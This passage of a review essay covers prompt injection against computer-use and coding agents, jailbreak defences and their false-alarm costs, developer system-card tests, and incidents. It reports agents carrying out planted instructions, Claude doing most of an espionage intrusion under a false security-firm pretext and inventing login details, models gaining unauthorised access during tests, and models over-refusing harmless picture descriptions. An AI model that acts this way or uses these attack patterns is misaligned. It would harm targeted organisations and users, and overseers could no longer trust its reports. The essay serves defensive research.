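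For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 120 of the 209 desktop attacks failed by the click measure, but only 44 of those left the task intact. The other 76 received a score of 3, which covers missed clicks but also agents that abandoned the task or produced output in a broken format. The researchers do not say how many cases were of each kind. Claude failed about 12 per cent of the desktop tasks without any attack, so some of the disruption would probably have happened anyway. It therefore adopted the false instruction in somewhere between 89 and 165 of the 209 attacks. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 290 of 300 cases, but most of the disagreements were between scores of 1 and 3, the distinction on which this range depends.

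The agents' own instructions explain a small part of the problem. The default desktop prompt included an instruction to trust what appeared on the screen, and the document prompt included one to comply with administrative notices, so an agent that obeyed a forged notice was in a sense doing what its operator had asked. Switching to neutral prompts, which removed these instructions and added one not to give such notices priority, lowered average attack success across all models and settings only from 55.2 to 50.6 per cent.

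A short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity did much more, cutting average attack success to 19.5 per cent. But the researchers report only attack success for this prompt, not the compromise rate or the agents' success on ordinary tasks, so it is unclear how many agents kept working and how many simply stopped. The effectiveness of warnings may also depend on the attack looking suspicious. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found that three warning prompts gave no protection against notices that looked routine.

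Even a score of 1 does not guarantee good judgement. Some agents with that score rejected the notice as suspicious, while others carried on without mentioning it. The second group may have been concentrating on the task, and might have followed a notice more relevant to it.

### Instructions in teaching pictures

Coding agents mostly act by submitting commands, so they don't depend on clicking buttons accurately. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests such agents on skills, which are shareable packages of instructions, tools and examples that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Some skills include annotated pictures that show how to do the work. The researchers altered these pictures in 36 skills so that an unauthorised step, such as sending data elsewhere or changing a security setting, looked like part of the procedure. They built 108 test cases from the altered skills and ran each in nine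 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives a model its tools.

They measured adoption and attack success separately. An agent counted as adopting a visual instruction if its record showed that it had committed to following the instruction or had tried to. An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the unauthorised operation to a tool, even if something then blocked it. Averaged over the nine combinations, adoption was 45.3 per cent and attack success 43.1 per cent. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6-sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, where adoption was 91.7 per cent and attack success 81.5 per cent.

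The gap between adoption and execution is much smaller here than the gap between attack success and compromise was on desktop screens. An agent can submit a command without having to click in the right place, and the success measure counts commands that fail to work. If this holds more widely, users of screen-clicking agents have some protection from their agents' clumsiness that users of coding agents lack.

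For seven combinations, the researchers also traced whether the agent recognised the planted instruction. The last column divides attempts by recognised instructions.

| Model and harness | Recognised | Attempted | Attempted, if recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, Claude Code | 53.7% | 50.9% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2.6, Codex | 70.4% | 65.7% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 75.9% | 62.0% | 82% |
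| Kimi-K3, Codex | 96.3% | 38.0% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Codex | 94.4% | 32.4% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Claude Code | 100.0% | 27.8% | 28% |
| Kimi-K3, Claude Code | 99.1% | 17.6% | 18% |

Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, resisted about half the attacks, almost entirely because it did not notice them. Kimi-K3 noticed nearly all of them and declined most. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because an agent that notices an instruction and ignores it without saying so can leave the same record as one that never noticed it. This ambiguity does not arise when an agent acts on the instruction, since that shows it noticed.

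The user would often see nothing wrong, because in 36.5 per cent of runs the agent completed the legitimate job and also submitted the unauthorised operation. For GPT-5.6-sol the figure was 72.2 per cent.

Writing the same instruction in the skill's text, with clean pictures, succeeded only 26.7 per cent of the time, less often than the picture version, which is the reverse of the document results. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures, because the picture version also changed the skill's text to direct the agent to the altered part of the picture as a step in the procedure. When the researchers restored the original text for Kimi-K3 and left the altered pictures in place, attack success fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent in Codex and from 17.6 to 1.9 per cent in Claude Code, below the text version's 14.8 and 13.0 per cent. For Kimi-K3 at least, a picture on its own was again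 less effective than text. Trusted text made the picture effective by telling the agent to use it, much as the user's permission did in the document study.

An agent has to judge whether an instruction in a picture belongs to the job the user gave it. It can't ignore every such instruction, because a skill's pictures are there to be followed. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) makes the same point about robots, which should obey some of the signs they see. Reconciling an invoice may require the agent to read a chart in the skill's example, but not to send the invoice to an address printed in the chart's footnote.

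## Trials of defences and their costs

Turning documents into page images helps against commands that a third party has planted in them, but it does nothing when the user argues for forbidden help. Defences against persuasion and misleading pictures can improve what the system detects in a request, change how it responds, or both. These defences all lower the attack success rate, but so does refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, so the choice of test matters as much as the result.

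Researchers tested each of the four defences below on fixed collections of attacks, so the results show how well a defence works against people who do not know about it. Someone who did know could look for attacks that evade it.

### Steering the first steps of reasoning

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, introduce SafeThink, which checks a model's reasoning while the model is still writing it. After each step, a separate safety model scores the reasoning so far from −1 to 1. SafeThink accepts step t only if

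R(x, z_1 … z_t) ≥ τ,

where x is the request, z_1 to z_t are the steps, R is the score and τ is the threshold, set at 0. If the score is lower, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples three replacements.

The researchers tested six open models that reason about pictures. In their comparison of defences, SafeThink cut the average attack success rate from 44.0 to 5.3 per cent. Opening every answer with a fixed sentence about safety cut it to 31.8 per cent, and preventing the models from reasoning cut it to 31.1 per cent. Preventing reasoning also lowered accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 63.5 to 54.4 per cent, while SafeThink left it almost unchanged.

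One of the attack collections includes persuasive prompts, each paired with several kinds of picture. The table gives attack success rates on these prompts for four of the models, averaged over the pictures. An attack counted as a success if any of three attempts produced harmful content, even if only in the model's reasoning.

| Model | Undefended | With SafeThink |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaV-o1 | 61% | 6% |
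| R1-Onevision | 42% | 11% |
| Vision-R1 | 34% | 5% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 18% | 7% |

The reductions for R1-Onevision and LlamaV-o1 were about as large on prompts built from standard jailbreak templates, so SafeThink seems to counter harmful reasoning in general rather than persuasion in particular.

When the researchers allowed steering only in the first few steps, three or fewer were enough to reduce attack success in the three models they tried. They suggest that a model settles on a plan at the start and then elaborates it.

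The wording of the phrase also matters. "Wait, think again" did not make the reasoning safe. On one set of picture attacks, even the best of 20 replacement steps stayed below the threshold without any phrase, while two samples could be enough with the phrase. These models could therefore produce safe continuations, but were very unlikely to do so without the phrase. Extra reasoning may help only if it addresses safety, which may also explain why it made GPT-oss safer when other reasoning models had become less safe than their base models.

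The phrase contains no information about the request, so SafeThink must work mainly by changing the model's decision. The evaluation cannot confirm that the new decisions are good, because the judge checked only for harmful content. An answer that became muddled after the interruption would count as safe. MathVista does not settle this, since a mathematics problem gives the safety model little reason to interrupt. But with a stricter threshold of 0.3, R1-Onevision's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 61.4 per cent, so SafeThink must have interrupted some harmless reasoning. A legitimate question about poisons or weapons would presumably trigger more interruptions.

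SafeThink added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds per answer. Its main weakness is its dependence on the safety model. GPT-4 judged about 10 per cent of the responses that scored above the threshold to be unsafe, and an attacker could look for requests that lead to innocent-looking reasoning. Results were similar with a second safety model, which suggests that SafeThink doesn't depend on one particular model, but they don't show what happens when someone tries to deceive the safety model.

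### Weighing two readings of a request

Flattery may have less effect on a guardrail, a separate filter model, because the guardrail doesn't answer the user, but it still has to infer the user's intent. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guardrail called ARBITER to write the strongest harmless reading of a message, then the strongest harmful one, then a short comparison. It then labels the message safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the words that led to that label.

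This should help more against time pressure, which isn't evidence that a request is harmless or harmful, than against a mention of a medical exam, which is evidence that it's harmless. An attacker who knows the method could focus on making the harmless reading convincing, as many persuasive prompts already do.

On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts and harmless lookalikes, ARBITER caught 96.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 7.6 per cent of the harmless ones. AprielGuard, an earlier guardrail, caught about as many harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the harmless ones. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless questions. Both tests use only typed text, so they hardly test perception. They also mix many kinds of attack, so they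 do not show how much ARBITER helps against persuasion.

It is less clear that weighing two readings is what makes ARBITER work. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every token of the target output. ARBITER's reasoning can take up to 88 tokens and the label only one or two, so the label has little influence on that average. Islam and colleagues therefore averaged the error within each part of the output first, then combined the parts:

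L = L_label + L_evidence + 0.5 L_choice + 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.1 L_format + 0.2 L_alignment.

Here L_choice is the error in picking one of the two readings, and L_alignment is lower when the comparison agrees with the correct reading.

The researchers trained versions of the guardrail on three datasets and tested each version on all three, giving nine combinations. With ordinary fine-tuning, the guardrail that weighed two readings scored lower than one with no reasoning in eight of the nine. With the new training method, it scored higher than a guardrail with ordinary reasoning in seven, but the average gain was only about 1 point on a 100-point scale, so most of the improvement came from the training method. The comparison doesn't include a guardrail trained with the new method but without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning is needed at all.

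Two people checked 200 examples and found that ARBITER's final label contradicted its own written comparison in about 15 per cent of them. The reasoning also raises the time per message from 0.07 to 0.66 seconds.

### Training on a written policy

One defence for pictures trains the model itself to reason about safety. *MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of examples, each with a picture, an instruction, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The reasoning starts with what matters in the picture, then moves to a rule from a written policy and ends with a justified decision. If an instruction asks for everything about a stranger photographed in the street, for instance, the reasoning goes from the visible person to a privacy rule against unsolicited profiling, and then to a refusal.

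The policies cover 20 kinds of risk. GPT-4o scored the examples, and the researchers kept only those with full marks. They report the dataset's size as 1,000 examples in one place and 11,930 in another.

MSR-Align was compared with two earlier safety datasets by training the same three models on each. The table shows the share of safe answers on MM-SafetyBench after each kind of training. The last column gives scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with pictures, before and after training on MSR-Align.

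| Model | SPA-VL | BeaverTails-V | MSR-Align | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | 67.7% | 67.2% | 95.8% | 38.6 → 36.1 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 59.1% | 69.7% | 97.0% | 32.1 → 30.0 |
| R1-VL | 63.4% | 72.5% | 95.0% | 29.3 → 28.9 |

The safety gains are large and were similar on two other benchmarks. The small drops in MM-Vet scores are inconsistent with the researchers' claim that training preserves or improves general ability, although training on the two older datasets usually reduced scores more.

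MSR-Align is meant to improve both perception and decision-making. Recognition scores on MM-Vet fell slightly for all three models, so better general perception probably does not explain the safer answers. The models may have learned to apply the rules better, or they may just refuse more often when a picture or instruction looks risky. Both would produce answers that count as safe, so the safety rates cannot be used to distinguish between them. MM-Vet shows that the models still answer ordinary questions, but it does not show how they treat harmless questions that look dangerous.

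The comparison also does not show that the written policy is responsible, because the datasets differ in their pictures, answers and amount of reasoning as well. A fairer test would train a second model on the same MSR-Align examples with the rules removed from the reasoning, then compare the two models on paired scenes like those in SAVeS, where only one picture in each pair contains a real hazard. If the policy helped, the model trained on it should name the real hazard more often without refusing more often on the safe scenes.

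Training has an advantage over a filter because it adds no separate component for an attacker to get past. But the attacker can still look for requests that the 20 policies handle badly.

### Why a filter can miss a small part of a picture

Suppose a pupil photographs a classroom noticeboard covered in timetables and posters, and asks the school's assistant to answer the questions in the bottom corner. The questions are this week's quiz, which takes up about 1 per cent of the picture. The pupil's typed message doesn't mention a quiz.

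A filter that gives the whole input one score may miss the quiz because nearly all of the input is harmless. LLaVA represents a picture as 576 visual tokens, so 1 per cent of the picture is about six tokens. If the board is divided into 50 regions, and 49 of them have a risk of 0.02 while the quiz has a risk of 0.90, the average risk is about 0.04. That is well below any sensible threshold, even though the highest risk is 0.90. Real filters do not simply average regions, but harmless surroundings can dilute their scores in a similar way.

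More accurate image recognition would solve only part of this problem, because the rule applies only when the pupil asks for answers to the quiz. The quiz is harmless if the pupil wants it translated or read aloud, and the message is harmless if it refers to a different corner of the board. A filter that scores the picture and the message separately can therefore read both correctly and still let the request through.

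### Checking what an instruction refers to

Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, propose a gate that looks for this combination before the model answers. COMIC first works out from the message what the user wants done and what kind of thing the message refers to, such as a highlighted phrase or a numbered step. It then uses text recognition and object detection to list the regions of the picture that could be meant. It keeps the five most plausible, estimates how risky the requested action would be on each, and takes the highest value:

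risk = max(p_1, …, p_5).

COMIC also gives the evidence a quality score q, which is low when the text is hard to read or several regions fit the message equally well. It forwards the request only if

risk < τ_s and q ≥ τ_q,

where τ_s and τ_q are thresholds set in advance. Uncertainty therefore leads to a block.

COMIC cut the success rate of 500 FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 58.6 to 0.08 per cent, while the best rival defence cut it to 4.2 per cent. Since 0.08 per cent of 500 is less than one attack, that figure can't be a simple count from one run. In a more varied set of 150 attacks on the same model, 2.7 per cent succeeded against COMIC and 2.1 per cent against the same rival. All four models in the trial are several generations old.

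COMIC changes perception by searching the picture more closely, and changes the decision by judging each action together with its target. The results do not show which change matters. They also count every blocked attack as a success, even if COMIC blocked it only because it couldn't read the picture, which is not evidence that it recognised the harm. The researchers limited this problem by removing images with unreadable text from the test where the attack depended on that text, but a breakdown of blocks by cause would be a better solution. They could also mark the correct region by hand and rerun COMIC to measure how much its performance suffers when it searches the wrong part of the picture.

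It is hard to judge how much COMIC hinders users with harmless requests. Oaphy and colleagues report that scores on MM-Vet stayed the same or rose, with MiniGPT-4 going from 20.0 to 24.9. But COMIC can only forward or block a request, which cannot improve the model's answers, so the rise must come from something else, such as variation between runs. A score that can drift by nearly 5 points could easily hide a moderate number of wrongful blocks. The share of harmless requests that COMIC blocked would be a more useful measure.

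Taking the highest of five risks also makes false alarms more likely. If COMIC had a 2 per cent chance of misjudging each harmless region, and its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one of the five regions in 9.6 per cent of harmless requests.

The gate added only 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per request. Oaphy and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work but name two weaknesses that such an attacker could exploit. COMIC cannot assess a region that its text recognition and object detection miss. It also assesses regions one at a time, so it may not detect harm spread across several, as in the multi-picture requests of MIR-SafetyBench.

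### Refusing to describe a picture

Defences like these can make a model refuse too much, and the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of that. In *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), the user makes a harmless request for a description of a picture that contains a written instruction. The benchmark pairs each of 1,200 harmful instructions, in 12 categories, with a harmless one of similar structure. The researchers consider safe partial help the best response to a harmful instruction, meaning that the model describes the picture and warns about the text without repeating harmful details.

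In tests, 18 models rarely gave safe partial help. The table shows results for five of them on pictures with harmful instructions. The last column is the share of refusals minus the share of answers with safe partial help, which gives the lowest possible share of answers that refused without offering such help.

| Model | Refused | Safe partial help | Refused without safe help |
|---|---|---|---|
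| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 2.2% | at least 0.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 14.5% | 12.9% | at least 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 3.2% | at least 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.2% | at least 70.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 0.7% | at least 69.6% |

The subtraction is necessary because the two categories overlap. The human answers used for comparison scored 100 per cent on both, so declining to repeat the harmful text evidently counts as a refusal even when the answer is also helpful. GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse at almost the same rate, but most of GPT-5-Nano's refusals could be the behaviour the researchers wanted.

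The models that rarely refused mostly described the picture directly, including the harmful text. It is debatable whether this is unsafe, because the picture contains a harmful question but no answer, and the user already has the picture. Ren and colleagues argue that repeating the text still spreads it, but accept that this is less dangerous than carrying out the instruction. GPT-5's low rate of safe partial help is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than GPT-4.1's refusal to describe 70 per cent of the pictures.

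The text was easy to read, so the models probably did not refuse because they misread it. But some models did misunderstand the task. Llama 4 Scout failed to describe 12.7 per cent of the pictures with harmless instructions, mainly because it treated the text in the picture as the user's request, an error that retraining it to refuse less would not fix.

A model may refuse a request about a toy because it mistakes the toy for a weapon, in which case it needs better perception. If it recognises the toy and still refuses, it needs to judge better when its rules apply. Separating these causes requires a label for each error, which *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides, with misrecognition as one of its classes.

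### When false alarms outnumber detections

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how many messages are harmful. If a share π of messages is harmful, and a guardrail catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

One version of ARBITER caught 87.85 per cent of harmful messages (r) and wrongly flagged 5.19 per cent of harmless ones (f) on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Only 56 per cent of the messages it flagged were harmful, which implies that about 7 per cent of all the messages were harmful. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 messages.

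| Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 (as in ToxicChat) | 625 | 87 | 482 | 56% |
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 514 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 518 | 2% |

If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, the guardrail would block almost six harmless messages for every harmful one it caught. False alarms outnumber detections whenever the harmful share of messages is below f / (f + r), where f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of harmful messages caught. For this guardrail, that threshold is 5.6 per cent. Training on ToxicChat more than halved the false-alarm rate, to 2.27 per cent, but that version would still produce about 225 false alarms and 90 detections on the same 10,000 messages.

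A second check on flagged messages can reduce false alarms. If a second guardrail had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would produce only 27 false alarms, but they would miss 23 of the 100 harmful messages instead of 12. In practice, two guardrails tend to make mistakes on the same messages, so false alarms would fall by less. A slow guardrail like ARBITER would suit the second check, because it would have to check only the messages that a faster one had flagged.

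The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Being asked to rephrase a question is a small nuisance, but having an account suspended or a question about an overdose refused could be serious. The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore differs between products, and developers cannot choose a defence if they know only its attack success rate.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

So far these false alarms have been accidents, but research published in August 2026 shows that an attacker can make safe inputs look unsafe to multimodal guardrails. The attacker wants to stop a system from doing legitimate work rather than to get forbidden help from it, and the victim may be another user. For example, if the school's assistant screened essays before marking them, a pupil who could alter a classmate's file might get it blocked.

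Ordinary changes to a picture can make a model refuse more often. Adding a noisy background to the DUAL-Bench pictures raised GPT-4.1's refusals from 70 to 82 per cent, although the text was still readable. A "DANGER" label made Qwen3-VL-32B refuse nearly every safe household scene. COMIC blocks any request that depends on a region it can't identify with confidence, so someone might get a harmless page blocked just by making it harder to read.

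Making the guardrail less sensitive would block fewer harmless requests but miss more real attacks. Passing unclear pictures to a person, or asking the user for a better copy, would avoid that trade-off but take more time. Tests of these defences should therefore include attackers who try to get harmful requests through and attackers who try to get harmless ones blocked, and should report how often each succeeds.

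## Developers' own tests and incidents in use

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran before release. System cards cover newer models than most academic studies do, but the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which figures to publish. Incidents in use provide a different kind of evidence because nobody designed them as tests.

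### Testing the model without its filters

Most of the published figures come from tests of the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that screen requests in the product, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests run without production safeguards. Failures should therefore be less common in the products than in these tests.

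The table compares newer models with earlier ones. The Claude figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT figures come from OpenAI. In the last two rows, lower figures are better.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | Claude Haiku 4.5: 66.6% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 84.3% |
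| Harmful computer-use requests refused | Claude Haiku 4.5: 58.9% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 82.6% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59% | GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

Haiku 5.5 looks much safer in conversation than as an agent operating a computer. In conversation it gave a harmless answer to 99.71 per cent of harmful requests, while as an agent it failed to refuse about 17 per cent. The two tests used different requests, and the conversation test used a near-final version of the Claude app's system prompt, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of letting the model act. The scoring also differs, because a muddled answer in conversation counts as harmless, but an agent that accepts a harmful task and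 then bungles it has still failed to refuse.

Haiku 5.5 also refused more of the harmful computer-use requests than Opus 5.5, a much more capable model. In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and it helped most often with legitimate and borderline security work. That pattern looks more like a general tendency to help than a failure to understand the requests.

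Astra's gain on cybersecurity jailbreaks may be exaggerated. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacking models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do badly. If the cybersecurity prompts came from the same process, the comparison favours Astra. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This helps to show that Astra can resist attacks unlike those it was trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair. MIR-SafetyBench had a similar problem.

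### Two ways to score a long conversation

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that read each reply and changed their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

pass rate = (1 − p)^n.

A model that failed 1 per cent of attempts would get through ten attempts without a failure 90 per cent of the time, and through a hundred 37 per cent of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI had kept the test's attackers out of Astra's training, so the improvement does not come only from familiarity with them.

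In conversations about mental health and self-harm, where a simulated user tries to draw out bad answers, OpenAI measures the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policy. If one reply in ten were harmful, the score would be 90 per cent, whereas the stricter measure would count the whole attempt as a failure.

Anthropic's multi-turn results vary by subject in ways that an average would mostly hide. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Haiku 5.5 did better than its predecessor on surveillance and influence operations but worse on weapons when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt.

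Like the multi-turn studies discussed earlier, these tests do not isolate the effect of persuasion, but they are still useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model's safety behaviour withstands a persistent user.

### Pictures and planted instructions

OpenAI's image test uses forbidden requests that combine text with a picture, and measures the share of answers that are safe. The score does not distinguish refusing a request from misunderstanding it. Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but that difference was not statistically significant. Misreading is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Astra is the more capable model and probably misreads less.

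In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks (those using planted instructions), up from 96.23 per cent. This figure is an average per query. In a test with Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios, even though OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. At the internal test's failure rate of 0.21 per cent, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3 per cent of the time, so the number of attempts explains part of the difference. The rest may be because Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks were a curated selection.

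Opus 5's 2.0 per cent, also on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, looks better than Astra's result, but the two tests may have used different attacks and safeguards, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be 2 or 3 per cent. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card, but Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

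Haiku 5.5 matched Anthropic's larger models in some adaptive tests but not on the Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Help Net Security notes that most of these tests were run without the production safeguards.

One of OpenAI's tests helps to separate finding an instruction from following it. The researchers gave an agent a browsing task in an environment that also contained a simulated message board, where posts urged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each found the board in at least 97.5 per cent of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent and followed the instructions in 52 per cent, while Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. Astra's good result therefore doesn't come from missing the board, although it may have read less of it in the runs where it did not engage.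 OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52 per cent is not an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use.

### Hackers posing as security testers

The best-known case of a false pretext used on a deployed model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

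Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. A few of the attempts succeeded.

The claim about the security firm was a false statement of fact, like the exam framing in the MedGemma study. Companies do hire people to attack their systems, and Claude had no way to check whether the systems' owners had agreed. Anthropic now runs a programme that lets security professionals apply for looser restrictions.

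Splitting the work into steps may have mattered more than the claim, but we can't tell because nobody ran the same tasks without the claim. A model that sees one harmless-looking step may comply because it doesn't understand what the step is for. If so, keeping track of the whole job would help more than firmer refusals.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results. These errors protected the targets a little, just as inaccurate clicking protected users of screen-clicking agents.

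Much of the account relies on Anthropic's own statements. The company did not name the victims or publish the technical evidence outsiders would need to confirm who the attackers were or how much of the work Claude did.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

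Concern about a bypass contributed to the order, which Anthropic says came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, published by The Straits Times, Reuters reported, based on one unnamed source, that Amazon's chief executive was among those who had raised security concerns with officials that week.

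It may not have been the only reason. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using the same method. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic disputed it. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

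Knowledge at Wharton is therefore right that officials feared someone could coax the models into revealing security flaws, but the case only weakly supports the persuasion research that the article describes. None of these accounts mentions flattery, authority or any other of Cialdini's principles. Financial Express refers only to a series of prompts, and Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. That is closer to reframing the request, because asking the model to fix flaws can reveal the same weaknesses as asking it to find them.

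How serious the bypass was depends on what it made available. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so a prompt can get past them without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These claims come from the company whose product was off the market, but anyone with the Amazon report could check them.

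An attack success rate would count the Amazon bypass the same as one that helped an expert build a new weapon. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what a user can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of task they work for, how much effort they take and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion.

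The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but the announcement gives no figure. Because the improvement came from the classifier, the 99 per cent figure is not evidence that the model itself became harder to persuade.

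In tests before release, Anthropic had found Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, about as good as earlier models at withstanding malicious attacks when acting as an agent. But a similar result can matter much more when the model is unusually good at hacking.

### Known cases and unknown attempts

Incidents show that a failure can happen in a product with its safeguards on. They cannot show how often, because the number that become known depends on three things:

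known incidents = attempts × success rate × detection rate.

Ten known incidents could come from a product that is fairly hard to misuse, if 1 per cent of 10,000 attempts succeeded and the developer detected a tenth of the successes. They could also come from a product with almost no protection, if all of 20 attempts succeeded and the developer detected half.

A company can miss incidents even when it has complete records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during testing. Anthropic found them in July 2026, when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. No customer was involved, but a company that can miss break-ins in its own tests can presumably miss them among its users. Better monitoring would make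 incidents seem more common even if the models had not changed. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks, while use of a downloaded open model may leave no record that its developer can see.

The number of attempts is known in developers' tests, but two problems can make the results less reliable. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the system that evaluated it and to analyse the results, so a fault in the model could have affected its own assessment. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Outside testers help more with the first problem than the second. Several, including the research organisation METR, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*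 (2026).

Developers' test results are sometimes consistent with incidents in use. VentureBeat describes a prompt injection that worked on Cowork, an Anthropic product for office tasks, about two weeks before the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for that model that persistent attackers got through more than half the time.

The persuasion used in these cases only partly matches the laboratory results. The GTG-1002 operators and the Amazon researchers both presented their requests as legitimate security work, which resembles the exam framing that worked on MedGemma and the authorisation documents in MMJailBench. Nobody has reported that either group relied on praise, family ties or time pressure, which raised compliance in the *PNAS* experiment. Such appeals may be less useful for serious attackers' requests, or those who wrote up the incidents may not have thought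 them worth mentioning.
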